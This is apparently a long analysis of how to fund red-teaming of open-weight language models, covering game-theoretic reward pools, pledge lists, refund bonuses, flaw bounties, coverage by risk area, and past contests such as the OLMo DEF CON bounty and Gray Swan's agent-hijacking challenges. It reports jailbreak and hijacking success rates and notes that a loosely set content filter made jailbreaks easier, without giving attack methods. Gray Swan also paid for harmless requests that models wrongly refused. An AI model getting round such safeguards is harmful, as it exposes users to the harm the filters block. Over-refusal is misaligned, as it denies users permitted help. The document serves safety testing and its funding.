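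At an assumed $100 an hour, thirty minutes of work costs $50 and two full working weeks cost $8,000. For a cost ratio of 0.1, the tester would have to stand to lose $500 in the first case and $80,000 in the second. Many people have enough at stake personally to justify a brief session, but probably only organisations that depend on the model would lose enough to justify two weeks. The other 190 works in the review describe automated methods, which replace most of the hours with computing costs and could lower *c* considerably for testers who have the hardware.

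Testing can be mentally taxing as well as time-consuming. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, a 2026 study, twenty people tried to draw harmful output from language models in 45-minute sessions. Effort scored highest on a standard workload questionnaire, mental demand was also high, and one participant asked to stop ten minutes early. Someone who finds a session upsetting may need more than the hourly rate to do another.

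Prize money gives a rough idea of what attracts people. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it also announced a red-teaming challenge for the smaller one with a $500,000 prize fund, according to Infosecurity Magazine. *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from the German machine-learning centre MCML, reports more than 5,900 participants and over 600 ranked entries. An equal split would have given each entry about $800, or each participant about $85. But entrants were competing for prizes and recognition, not an equal share, so these averages are only a loose guide to how much they put into testing. In another competition, run by Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, the ten best contestants won between about $2,600 and $9,300 each. Those figures don't account for the hours spent by everyone who won nothing.

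There is even less evidence about *a*. It is probably low for students and hobbyists, who can delete the model and download another. A self-interested tester also doesn't count harm to strangers towards it. The cost ratio for a typical independent volunteer is therefore more likely to be above 0.5 than below 0.1, unless enjoyment, reputation or concern for others makes the work worth doing anyway. If the ratio is above 0.5, a funder should budget for wages. A pool of one or two times *c* makes sense mainly for a community of firms that rely on the same model.

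### Who fills the pool

In the model, the reward money comes from outside the game. Chen and colleagues call this institutional rewarding and contrast it with peer rewarding, in which the players pay to reward each other. Peer rewarding creates a second dilemma, because everyone wants volunteers to be rewarded but would rather others paid. Game theorists call players who leave the payment to others second-order free-riders.

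Pal and Hilbe (2022), in *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding*, modelled players who first choose whether to contribute and then whether to pay to reward others. If players meet at random and nobody can find out how a player has treated contributors in the past, both the rewards and the contributions disappear. If such information spreads easily enough, people reward contributors to attract future contributions. In larger groups, however, very generous rewards discourage others from rewarding, because a few people's rewards are then enough to keep everyone contributing. For model testing, this suggests that companies might reward testers to be known for it, but that a visible, generous sponsor could lead the others to withdraw.

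A compulsory fee avoids the problem. Chen and colleagues point out that their results stay the same if every player must pay an equal share of the pool, because volunteers and non-volunteers pay the same fee. For the twenty users, $84 each would fund a $1,680 pool and cut the average expected loss by more than $10,000. Almost any user should accept that trade. But nobody has the power to collect a fee from strangers who download a free model. A trade association or a cloud platform could charge its own members or customers.

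Voluntary funding might still work in some cases. Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *Rewards and the evolution of cooperation in public good games*, found that voluntary reward funds can start cooperation in threshold games and turn free-riders into cooperators, even when people see little risk of collective failure. Institutional punishment is often too expensive to start with few contributors.

### Later models

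No known later paper disputes the central result, that a large enough shared pool removes the trap, but several have relaxed its assumptions. Chen and colleagues listed the main assumptions: an infinite population that mixes at random, a reward that doesn't depend on success, an equal split regardless of how much each volunteer does, an all-or-nothing threshold, and no punishment.

*Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* (Góis, Santos and colleagues, 2019) is the closest extension. It keeps the equal split and the threshold but uses a population of fifty, in which people imitate imperfectly and occasionally choose at random. As the reward budget grows, the tipping point moves down and finally disappears, as in the 2013 model. In one of the paper's main cases, groups of ten need five cooperators and the cost ratio works out at 0.2. Chen and colleagues' formula gives a critical pool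 of 1.6*c* for that case, and the paper's high-budget example is above that, at 2*c*. So the result doesn't seem to depend on an infinite population or perfect imitation.

Góis and colleagues also compared rewards with penalties for people who don't cooperate. Rewards were better at getting cooperation started, and penalties were better at keeping it high. The best policy was to reward while fewer than half cooperated and then switch to penalties. If the funder can't observe how many people are cooperating, switching late does less harm than switching early, at least when the required number is low and people see little risk. The funder of a bounty for open-weight models can only use rewards, since nobody can fine a downloader for failing to test, but rewards are the part of the policy that addresses the trap.

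Paying the same people over many rounds changes the outcome again. In *Evolutionary branching and consistency in human cooperation*, Glaubitz and Fu (2023) rewarded only players who cooperated in every round of a repeated threshold game. The population split into volunteers who always cooperated and free-riders who never did. Penalties for consistent free-riders produced no such split. A larger reward could make everyone cooperate, because a player who lapsed once would save one round's cost but lose the whole reward. For model testing, the split would be better, because a standing group of regular testers removes much of the uncertainty about turnout, whereas most of the work is wasted if everyone tests every model. But when players could adjust their behaviour to what they had done in the previous round, the split formed and collapsed repeatedly. Fu named a behavioural experiment as a next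 step in Dartmouth's *For Cooperation That Lasts, Reward Beats Punishment* (2026), an article about the published version, so there is no evidence yet that people divide in this way.

*Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (Duong, Durbac and Han, 2025) calculates the expected spending of an institution that pays a fixed amount per cooperator in a finite population, including in a threshold game. Such an institution spends more as more people cooperate, whereas a shared pool caps spending in advance. *Coevolutionary dynamics of population and institutional rewards in public goods games* (2023) lets the reward change with the population, instead of assuming a constant budget as most earlier models do. A bounty could similarly grow each week until enough testers had signed up.

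The size of the reward needed depends more on the all-or-nothing threshold than on the size of the population. Chen and colleagues note that when every contribution adds the same amount to the public good, as in the many-person prisoner's dilemma, significant cooperation takes much higher rewards. No volunteer's contribution is ever decisive in that case, so the pool has to provide nearly all of the incentive, as it does for testers with a weak stake. If flaws in a model turn up one by one and no particular test is decisive, the pools calculated for the twenty users are too small.

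## Paying only on success, refunds and pledges

A funder might reasonably object to paying a lone tester when the group needs five, and offer to pay only if five people test. Chen and colleagues suggested studying such a reward but did not study it. The results below for success-only pools and conditional pledges are new, unpublished derivations from their set-up.

### A pool that pays only on success

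If the funder pays out δ only when at least *k* people volunteer, the average bill is δ times the chance of that happening. Everyone in the group has an equal chance of a share, but only the fraction *x* who volunteer can collect one. So each volunteer can expect

δ · Pr(at least k of N volunteer) / (Nx)

This replaces the reward term for the unconditional pool. When hardly anyone volunteers, the chance of reaching five is so small that the expected payment is close to zero. A lone tester among the twenty users still loses $1,200, however large the pool. The trap therefore remains for every *k* of two or more.

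The pool barely makes the trap easier to escape either. A $6,000 pool, which would cover five tests in full, lowers the tipping point only from 11.1% to 10.4%. A $24,000 pool, enough to pay all twenty users to test, lowers it to about 9.2%. The effect is small because the pool pays a tester only when at least four others are testing. A fifth tester already saves $12,000 by taking part, and an extra $1,200 from the pool raises that by only a tenth.

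A success-only pool is more useful to a community that is already testing. A $6,000 pool raises the upper state from 34% to 41% and the chance of reaching the minimum from 87% to 96%. An unconditional pool of the same size does about as well for such a community. So the success condition saves the funder money mainly when few people are testing, which is when the community most needs the money.

Without a reward, the fifty users can't sustain any volunteers. A $10,000 pool that pays only on success gives them a stable state with about six volunteers and a 70% chance of success, but they reach it only if something else first raises the volunteering rate above about 7%.

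### Signing up before anyone works

The success condition works much better when it applies to the work as well. Suppose users put their names on a list, and those who have signed test the model only if there are at least five names. If fewer than four others sign, a signature costs nothing, because nobody has to work. If exactly four others sign, it brings about the testing, so the signer saves *a* and pays *c*. If five or more others sign, the signer pays *c* for a test the group didn't need. The average gain from signing is

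a · Pr(exactly k−1 others sign) − c · Pr(at least k−1 others sign)

When signatures are rare, the work hardly ever goes ahead, and when it does, each signer was almost certainly decisive. The gain is therefore positive near zero whenever *a* is larger than *c*. For the twenty users, the average gains compare as follows:

| Share who volunteer or sign | Testing, no reward | Testing, $6,000 pool on success | Signing a pledge, no pool |
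|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$1,200 | −$1,200 | +$0.36 |
| 5% | −$1,065 | −$1,050 | +$120 |
| 11% | −$15 | +$150 | +$1,005 |
| 20% | +$1,420 | +$1,975 | +$1,965 |
| 50% | −$1,110 | −$515 | −$1,110 |

Under the same copying rule as before, signing spreads from any starting level above zero and settles at about 35%. The list then reaches five names 88% of the time. The $1,680 unconditional pool did only slightly better, at 90%, though the list costs the funder nothing.

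Pledges also work at cost ratios that would otherwise rule out volunteering, as long as *c* is below *a*. About 10% of the fifty users, or five on average, would sign, and they would reach the minimum 57% of the time. The funder would have to pay about $4,750 to get a similar result from an unconditional pool.

But a list works poorly when users have little at stake. If each of the twenty users stands to lose only $2,400, 16% sign and the chance of getting five names is 22%. If the loss is smaller than the cost of a test, nobody has a reason to sign. The funder can then add a success-only pool. The list removes the pool's main defect, because nobody works unless the list fills. The first people have a reason to sign if *a* + δ/*k* exceeds *c*. Users who stand to lose $600 and whose test costs $1,200 would start signing once the pool passed $3,000.

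### Empty lists and broken promises

If nobody has signed, one signature changes nothing, so each user would neither gain nor lose by signing. Game theorists call this a weak equilibrium. In practice, even a small inconvenience could keep the list empty. If signing takes $20 worth of time, the twenty users again have a tipping point, at about 3%.

A bigger worry is that people who sign may not deliver. If exactly five of the twenty users have signed, each is in the same position as one of five named testers, and testing is worthwhile for each if every other signer has at least a 56% chance of delivering. For the fifty users, whose tests are more expensive, the figure is 71%. So when exactly five people sign, each has reason to deliver without outside enforcement, provided they trust the others to do the same. If seven have signed, two can drop out without harm, so the seven face a volunteer's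 dilemma again.

That is a reason to close the list at five, but people also fall ill or get busy. If each signer delivers 80% of the time, five signers will complete five tests only a third of the time, while eight will complete at least five 94% of the time. An organiser could close the list at five and keep a ranked reserve, calling on the next person only when someone drops out. Each active tester would then know that the group was counting on them, at least until a replacement started.

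### Tabarrok's contract

The economist Alexander Tabarrok designed a contract that gives people a reason to sign up even when nobody else has. His paper *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998) begins with a town that needs a six-foot dike to hold back a flood. The mayor announces that work will start only if enough people turn up at the town hall. This removes the risk of building half a dike, but people may still stay at home and leave the work to others. If the mayor instead says that work will start only if everyone takes part, it is an equilibrium for everyone to turn up, but also for nobody to.

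The contract adds a payment for failure:

1. An entrepreneur offers each of *N* people a contract with a price *S*, a failure payment *F* and a minimum number of acceptances *K*.
2. Each person accepts or refuses.
3. If fewer than *K* accept, the entrepreneur pays *F* to everyone who accepted and produces nothing.
4. If *K* or more accept, each of them pays *S*, and the entrepreneur produces a public good worth *V* to everybody, including those who refused.

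Suppose *K* equals *N* and *S* is a little below *V*. If all the others accept, accepting earns *V* − *S*, while refusing makes the contract fail and earns nothing. If anyone else refuses, accepting earns *F* and refusing still earns nothing. Accepting is therefore best whatever the others do. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives the example of a donor who pays $80 toward a good they value at $100. The donor gains $20 if the contract succeeds and collects the bonus if it fails. In theory everyone accepts, so the entrepreneur never pays the bonus.

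The result is weaker when *K* is smaller than *N*, because someone who expects enough others to accept would rather refuse. The contract still succeeds in every equilibrium where nobody randomises, with exactly *K* acceptances. But it can fail if people's valuations are private. In one of Tabarrok's examples, a large group's valuations are spread evenly between zero and one, and the entrepreneur's most profitable contract succeeds only half the time.

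For model testing, users pledge a test instead of money, and those who sign get cash if too few people do. Suppose the funder promises the twenty users $50 per signature if the list closes with fewer than five names. The first person to sign now expects to gain, so an empty list is no longer an equilibrium. The funder can owe at most $200, for four signatures, and once signing settles at 35% the average payout is about $22 per model. The bonus gets people to start signing but hardly changes how many eventually do.

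A funder who knows the community could instead approach five users and require all five to sign. Anyone with more at stake than the test costs would then do best to sign, whatever they expect the other four to do. If any of the five refused, the arrangement would fail, and the funder would owe up to $200 before trying again with someone else.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *the economics of the asteroid deflection problem* warned that some people would pledge to projects they didn't care about in the hope of collecting the bonus. A crowdfunding site can take their money if the project succeeds, but someone who has promised a week of red-teaming can disappear. To discourage this, signers could each pay a deposit of, say, $300 and get it back when they deliver or if the list fails. The deposit would also put off students and hobbyists, so it suits a community of companies better.

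Another LessWrong post, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, argues that these contracts are unlikely to raise much money, because it is hard to identify many people who value a good above some floor. This would matter a lot for testing if the minimum were fifty such people, but less if five were enough.

### Refunds in the laboratory

Experiments on refunds use money, but some have the same payoffs as a pledge to work. In *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, Cadsby and Maynes (1999) ran 45 sessions with groups of ten students, each of whom received ten tokens per round. In twelve sessions, each student had to contribute all ten tokens or none. If at least five contributed, the group reached the required fifty tokens and all ten students received a reward. With a money-back guarantee, contributors lost their tokens only if the group succeeded,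 just as pledgers work only if the list fills.

| Reward per person | Cost ratio | Rounds that succeeded without a refund | Rounds that succeeded with a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 tokens | 0.91 | 1 of 50 | 4 of 25 |
| 20 tokens | 0.5 | 5 of 39 | 8 of 25 |
| 30 tokens | 0.33 | 3 of 50 | 10 of 25 |

Overall, 6% of rounds succeeded without a refund and 29% with one, so most rounds still failed even with a refund. At the middle reward, the pledge formula predicts an average of 3.9 contributors and success in 34% of rounds, close to the group's actual 4.0 and 32%. The fit is worse at the other rewards. At the lowest, the formula predicts an average of less than one contributor, but the group averaged 3.3. At the highest, it predicts success in about 62% of rounds, but the group succeeded in 40%. There was only one refund session per reward, so the close match at the middle reward may be due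 to chance.

When students could contribute any amount, the guarantee mattered more at higher thresholds. It raised late contributions by about 60 tokens at a threshold of 75 and by about 24 at 50, but had no clear effect at 25. Cadsby and Maynes describe a similar pattern in an earlier experiment by Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker (1989), who set thresholds of 108, 216 and 248 tokens for groups of four. In that experiment, the guarantee greatly improved provision at the two higher thresholds, although the gain from success also rose with the threshold.

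Groups with a guarantee and a small reward often fell just short of their target. One group averaged 47 of the 50 tokens it needed but reached the target in only 7 of 25 rounds. A near miss matters more for testing than for fundraising. If four people sign a list that needs five, four willing testers do no testing, and the community never learns of any flaws they would have found. A pledge list depends more on the all-or-nothing assumption than an ordinary pool does.

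A refund also leaves people with an incentive to let others contribute. Ledyard (1993), in *Public Goods*, describes a 1986 experiment by Dawes and colleagues in which members of seven-person groups each decided once whether to contribute $5. A refund raised the share who contributed from 51% to 61% when the group needed three contributors, and from 64% to 65% when it needed five. When the experimenters instead removed the extra profit from not contributing, the share was 86% with three needed and 93% with five.

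An organiser of model testing could copy this by giving the results only to those who tested. Tabarrok's theory supports this, because accepting the contract is the best choice for any *K* if people who refuse it can't use the good. But keeping the results secret would leave everyone else using an under-tested model. Giving testers the results a few weeks early might keep some of the incentive, although even that delay is hard to justify for a dangerous flaw.

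### Visible lists and early signatures

*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) tested refund bonuses in a setting closer to a public sign-up list. Groups of ten students had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. The project was worth between 20 and 100 to each student, who alone knew the figure, and about 600 to the whole group. Students could contribute several times, and everyone saw each contribution immediately. If a group fell short, its members got refunds, and in some groups they also got a bonus of 20% of what they had pledged.

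| | Refund only | 20% bonus at any time | 20% bonus in the first minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall when a project failed | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Median time until one person could profitably finish the job | 88 seconds | 110 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Average bonus cost per project | none | 21 | 13 |

Projects succeeded clearly more often with either bonus than with the plain refund. The two bonuses' success rates did not differ by a statistically significant amount, but the early bonus cost less. In groups with only a refund, a slow start usually led to failure, because people who saw little cooperation in the first minute were less likely to contribute in the second. When the bonus was available throughout, many people waited until the final seconds, and some projects failed because too few contributed. In all three conditions, projects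 succeeded less often over repeated rounds as people contributed later.

A testing list with a deadline would probably have the same problem, so a failure bonus should go only to those who sign early. A small side experiment is closer to the case of five places. Only the first five students to contribute at least 50 could earn a fixed bonus, and 56% of projects succeeded. When the bonus required only 30, 48% succeeded, barely more than with a plain refund.

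Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (*Signaling Quality*, 2025) add that offering a refund bonus can signal a good project, because the organiser of a strong project is less likely to have to pay it. Tabarrok wrote in *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) that refund bonuses work in laboratory experiments. But these experiments collected money on the spot, so they don't measure how many people who promise to do work later do it.

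In theory, a visible list could solve the problem without a bonus. Suppose the twenty users decide publicly, one after another, in a fixed order, and nobody can change their mind. The last five will sign if the list is still empty when it reaches them, because each knows that refusing would cost $12,000. The first fifteen can foresee this and decline. The list ends with exactly five names, but only if everyone is sure that the last five have enough at stake. A real website has no fixed order, and each user can wait for somebody else.

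Finished tests change later users' incentives more reliably than signatures do. If one of the twenty publishes a test, the rest need only four more. In the unrewarded game, this lowers the tipping point from 11% to 7%. A second published test lowers it to under 4%, a third to under 1%, and after a fourth there is no trap. A funder could therefore commission two tests for $2,400, publish them and ask for three more. Fundraisers use seed money in a similar way. *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* reports that in a university campaign that approached 3,000 households, raising the announced seed money from 10% to 67% of the goal increased contributions nearly sixfold.

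### Refunding work

Of these rules, a success-only pool suits labour worst, because a funder can't refund a week of work. Testers bear the risk that others won't turn up, and they don't learn whether they will be paid until they have done the work. For users with a strong stake, a closed list of five places with a small bonus for early signers is better, because it settles turnout before anyone starts. For testers with little at stake, each place also needs a payment on delivery.

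If partial testing is valuable, the funder can let people start straight away and compensate them if the group falls short. For example, the funder could pay each tester $1,200 if fewer than five people test, and nothing otherwise. Testers would then bear the cost only when the group succeeds, so they would have the same incentives as in the pledge game. About 35% of the twenty users would test, and the funder would pay about $520 per model on average and $4,800 at most. Adding $50 to each payment would give the first tester a reason to start. This is much cheaper on average than the $1,680 pool, with nearly the same chance of success, and the community keeps any completed tests.

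But this rule pays people when the group fails, so it is safe only when testers care about the result. If the payment were $1,250 and testers had no personal stake, they would test only while they expected the group to fall short. Participation among the twenty would settle at about 7%, or one or two testers per model, and the funder would pay for a shortfall almost every time.

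## Paying for flaws or paying for coverage

The payment rules described so far all pay for a finished test, regardless of the result. Most real schemes pay for findings instead. A finding shows users one weak spot, but a required minimum concerns how much of the model people have examined, and paying for findings doesn't necessarily get more of it examined.

### Three things to pay for

A funder can pay for each completed test, for each flaw it accepts, or for the best entries in a contest.

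Testers paid a fixed fee per test earn the same whether or not they find a flaw, so they have no reason to avoid a model that looks solid. But they gain most by doing the least work that will pass for a test, and they may be tempted to go easy on whoever pays them. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises the objection about going easy on the payer against American schemes in which AI developers would typically choose and pay the bodies that certify them. Connecticut enacted a pilot with up to five such bodies in spring 2026. A pool funded by users or a foundation avoids this conflict of interest, as long as the developer doesn't pick the testers.

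Paying per flaw avoids paying idle testers, because testers must submit evidence of a flaw to be paid, but it shifts the risk of finding nothing to the tester. If a careful test costs *c* and has a probability *q* of finding a flaw that the funder accepts, the bounty must exceed *c*/*q* for the tester to expect a profit. For a $1,200 test, that means more than $2,400 if half of all tests find such a flaw and more than $12,000 if one in ten does.

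The same problem makes a shared pool more expensive. Suppose the funder splits the pool only among those of the twenty users from earlier sections who find a flaw, and keeps the money if nobody does. Each test has an independent one-in-ten chance of finding one. In a new calculation using Chen and colleagues' formula, the pool needed to remove the trap rises from about $1,660 to about $12,200. Participation then settles at about 43%, and the funder pays out an average of $7,100 per model, more than the $6,000 it would cost to hire five testers.

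Prizes for the best entries can encourage people who expect to win to do long, original work, but they give everyone else little reason to start. They also give contestants a reason to keep quiet about what they have already tried, so others may repeat it.

### Better models, lower pay

When testers are paid per flaw, they earn less for the same work as models become harder to break. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a three-week contest run by Gray Swan, a company that hosts public red-teaming competitions. In it, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 AI models. They succeeded 0.5% of the time against the strongest model and 8.5% against the weakest. At a flat price per success, a tester would earn on average 17 times as much per attempt from the weakest model as from the strongest.

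A flat price also favors the less valuable findings. Gray Swan re-ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models. Attacks that had beaten the strongest model worked on each of the others between 44% and 81% of the time, while attacks on weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. The flaws that were hardest to find were the most likely to affect other models.

A funder can raise the bounty as success gets rarer, but has to guess by how much. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already saturated commonly used tests of robustness. By then, a bounty set a year earlier could have been far too small to pay for a tester's time.

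### Auditors who have nobody to catch

A second problem arises when the developer responds to the testing. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which governments license private regulators, called auditors in the journal version (Bova et al., 2024), and AI companies must use one. Each auditor chooses between expensive checks that catch unsafe development 60% of the time and cheap checks that catch nothing. Companies see which kind of auditor they have before they decide whether to develop safely.

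The paper compares two payment rules. "Bounty incentives" pay an auditor only for catching an unsafe company. "Vigilant incentives" pay every auditor, but the government takes the money back if it discovers unsafe conduct that the auditor missed. In the paper's main example the expensive checks cost 1 unit and the payment is 1.2. If companies behave safely only when the checks are good, the auditor's profits are:

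| | Expensive checks | Cheap checks |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty incentives | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant incentives | +0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a good auditor deters the company from unsafe conduct, finds no violations, and never collects, so a bigger bounty doesn't help. Under the vigilant rule, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of good checks.

Bova and colleagues then simulated fifty auditors and fifty companies that tend to copy more successful peers. With bounties, auditors learned to skip the investment, and companies stayed unsafe when society would have preferred safety. With vigilant incentives, many auditors invested, but some became complacent once companies were behaving well. Very generous payments also had a drawback, because auditors then slowed down companies whose risks were low.

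The lesson applies to open-weight models when a developer expects outside testing and fixes the model's flaws before release. Volunteers then find little, and a flaw bounty pays them nothing for having caused the improvement. The rest of the theoretical model fits less well, because nobody can force a developer to accept volunteer testing and no government checks for flaws the volunteers missed.

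The last gap matters to anyone who wants to copy the vigilant rule by holding back part of each tester's fee. If a careful test costs $1,200 and a superficial one $100, a tester saves $1,100 by being superficial. Suppose three models in ten have a flaw that only the careful test would catch, and someone else later exposes half of these flaws. A superficial tester then has a 15% chance of losing the money held back, so the careful test is worthwhile only if that amount is more than $7,300. Like a flaw bounty, this penalty is weaker when flaws are rare. Inspecting the work itself would probably be cheaper.

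### The OLMo event of 2024

The fullest record of a bounty on an open model dates from August 2024, before the current generation of models. The AI Village, a group at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, invited attendees to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. It said it would pay a small bounty for each report the developer accepted. Reports would need statistical evidence rather than a single bad answer, and independent experts would help settle disputes. A flaw meant a departure from the model card, the document that sets out what a model is for and how it should behave. The organisers had deliberately filled OLMo's card with ambitious claims.

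*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a bounty in which 495 people took part over two days and filed 200 reports. Judges from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 pool.

The judges changed the rules during the event. Many early reports contained one prompt that made the model misbehave, which proves little about a system whose answers vary. According to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, the judges raised the main bounty from $50 to $500 for evidence that the model card needed changing, and added a $50 award for a single valid prompt. They reviewed all the reports again and paid more than twenty at the lower rate. Most of these were jailbreaks, and McGregor and colleagues write that people could mass-produce them to collect $50 each. From the second day, jailbreaks no longer qualified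 for $50, though they could still earn $500 with broader evidence.

The vast majority of reports concerned OLMo's content filter, a separate model that screens out harmful requests and answers. While processing them, the judges discovered that they had set the filter to be more permissive than they expected, which made jailbreaks easier. Many of the reports reflected this setting, directly or indirectly, so dozens of people had in effect documented the same weakness, and the rest of the model card got much less attention.

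Two participants did especially well. The more productive, a security engineer, began with individual jailbreaks, was annoyed when the judges stopped accepting them, and went on to show more systematic failures. He earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 awards, which also drew the mass-produced entries.

A policy researcher won the prize for best single submission and describes the event in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. This tester too had started with a jailbreak and earned a bounty for it. On the second day, the researcher looked for gaps in the model card and noticed that it didn't cover legal advice, an area almost everyone else had ignored. OLMo gave such advice freely and summarised laws that don't exist. The judges asked for twenty examples instead of the original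 eight, then added a warning to the card.

Judging took a lot of work. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review, and the judges sent most reports back at the first stage because the flaw was insignificant. Some reports needed a lawyer to assess them. The team believes it coped partly because the participants had similar backgrounds, which may also be why they tested similar things.

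Splitting the money equally would have avoided much of this judging, but each of the 495 participants would have received about $20, even though most of them can't have filed a report of their own.

### Ten prizes for gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI's challenge for its smaller open-weight model ran for three weeks. The $500,000 fund paid for ten prizes of $50,000. Each entry could contain up to five findings, with experiments that others could reproduce.

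MCML's figures of 5,900 participants and 600 entries probably count people who signed up and teams that submitted something. Holistic AI, one of the ten winners, writes of more than 600 competing teams. Such gaps are normal. HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* reports 504 registrants in a different contest but only 217 active players, about a third of whom completed the final challenge. A funder who counts sign-ups towards a required minimum would badly overestimate how much testing was done.

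With ten prizes for about 600 entries, the average team had a 1 in 60 chance of winning, and a team could place in the top twenty and still win nothing. Weedon notes in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* (2025) that the contest rewarded "novel" vulnerabilities that nobody had identified before. A team that spent the three weeks confirming that the model resisted every known attack in some area would have had nothing to enter. At the $1,200 per test assumed for the twenty users, the same fund would have paid for more than 400 commissioned tests. Those tests would probably have produced fewer original discoveries, but the funder could have chosen what they covered.

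### Gray Swan's Arena

The closest thing to a shared pool was one part of the contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK's AI Security Institute in spring 2025. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* divided the $171,800 in prize money as follows:

| Prize money | What it rewarded |
|---|---|
| $86,000 | High places on the leaderboards for most successes |
| $45,000 | Each success, in proportion to the total |
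| $25,800 | Being first to break a model on every target in a weekly round |
| $10,000 | Finding harmless requests that models wrongly refused |
| $5,000 | A newcomer's first success |

As in Chen and colleagues' pool, each share of the $45,000 shrank as others succeeded, but the money was divided among successes rather than among people, so someone with a hundred successes got a hundred times as much as someone with one. Participants had to earn $100 in total before they received any cash. Of the thousands who took part, 161 won money.

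The contest did cover its whole list, which paired 44 harmful behaviours with 22 models for at most 968 combinations. Gray Swan reports that participants broke every model on every behaviour. Each participant could score only once per combination, but there were still 62,000 successes in all, an average of 64 per combination. The top five contestants each scored on 924 combinations, so each covered nearly the whole list alone. The repetition helped Gray Swan compare models, and the three with the highest attack success rates all had open weights. But nearly all of the repetition was unnecessary for someone who only wants to reach minimum coverage.

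Gray Swan announced its largest contest yet in October 2026. It offered $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI for hijacking AI agents, with new scenarios every week until 2 November (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people were both able and willing to red-team leading models, because testing agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The best performer on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne. The community still has about 15,000 members, measured by its chat channel, but Fredrikson said that "it definitely would be shrinking" without the company's efforts.

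Fredrikson sells red-teaming and recruits from this community, so these remarks aren't impartial, but they are plausible. The main problem is that the extra skill and preparation raise *c*, the cost of a test, which can end volunteering altogether. A smaller group is not a problem in itself in the volunteer's dilemma. Fredrikson also thought that a student from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience, and the new site has beginners' challenges and training certificates, which would lower *c* for newcomers.

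None of the OLMo, gpt-oss or Gray Swan events set a minimum amount of testing, and none split its money equally among everyone who tested. They therefore can't show whether an equal split would have attracted enough testers, or whether anyone would have held back in the hope that others would do the work. They are better evidence of where people direct their effort when payment depends on findings.

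### Ten testers, ten areas

Suppose a model has ten risk areas and a rule requires ten testers. If each tester picks an area at random, the chance that a given area is left out is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The ten testers therefore cover an average of 10 × (1 − 0.9^10), or about 6.5 areas. The chance that they cover all ten is about 1 in 2,800.

If testers arrive one at a time, the first always covers a new area. Finding the second area takes an average of 10/9 testers, the third takes 10/8, and the last takes ten. Covering all ten areas therefore takes about 29 testers on average. A funder who wants a 90% chance of full coverage needs 44.

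Real testers don't choose at random, as the OLMo event showed. The next table gives the averages when one area is more popular and the remaining testers spread evenly over the other nine.

| How testers choose | Areas covered by ten testers | Testers needed to cover all ten |
|---|---|---|
| One area assigned to each | 10 | 10 |
| At random | 6.5 | 29 |
| Half go to one popular area | 4.9 | 51 |
| Eight in ten go to one popular area | 2.8 | 127 |

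With fewer areas, the problem is smaller but still serious. Five testers who choose at random among the four risks in the EU's code of practice cover all four only 23% of the time. In the twenty-user example, a $1,680 pool gives a 90% chance of getting at least five testers. If those testers choose at random, they have only about a 50% chance of covering all four areas. A funder who counted only the number of testers would often think the minimum had been reached when a whole area had been missed.

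### Getting testers into neglected areas

Assigning areas is the simplest remedy. An organiser who already keeps a closed list of places, as in the previous section, can attach an area to each place with almost no extra work. Each area needs a competent person, and a biologist can't stand in for a network security specialist. The organiser would have to pay more for places in areas with few experts, or keep them open longer.

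When nobody has the authority to assign people, a funder can instead offer a separate pot of money for each area. Suppose the funder puts $1,500 on each of the four areas and splits each pot among the people who test that area. A newcomer who sees two testers in one area and none in another can expect $500 in the first and $1,500 in the second. But if everyone has to choose at once, equal pots at best lead testers to choose areas uniformly at random, and ten testers would still cover only 6.5 of ten areas on average, so testers also need a public list of who is working on what.

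Dividing the work into areas also changes the underlying game. Suppose the twenty users' $12,000 loss splits into $3,000 for each of four areas, and one test per area is enough. Each area is then a volunteer's dilemma in Diekmann's original form, which has no trap. Even so, without a reward each area gets tested only about 62% of the time, and if people decide about each area separately, all four get tested only 15% of the time. Pots of about $2,100 per area, or about $8,300 in total, would raise each area's chance of being tested to 90%. Naming one tester for each area and paying their costs would take $4,800 in total.

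Past contests have adjusted pay by area in cruder ways. The OLMo judges cut the reward for the most commonly reported kind of flaw, and Gray Swan set aside $10,000 for finding cases where models refuse too much, which people looking for harmful output would otherwise ignore.

Automated testers also tend to crowd. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment with two automated red-teaming tools, which found 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks. The researchers retrained the same small model separately on each set. In the hardest test, new attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger set in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other model in 11. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the larger set also did worse in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think this is partly because the tools kept rewording a few tricks. Both tools had checks to force variety,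 but these measured differences in wording.

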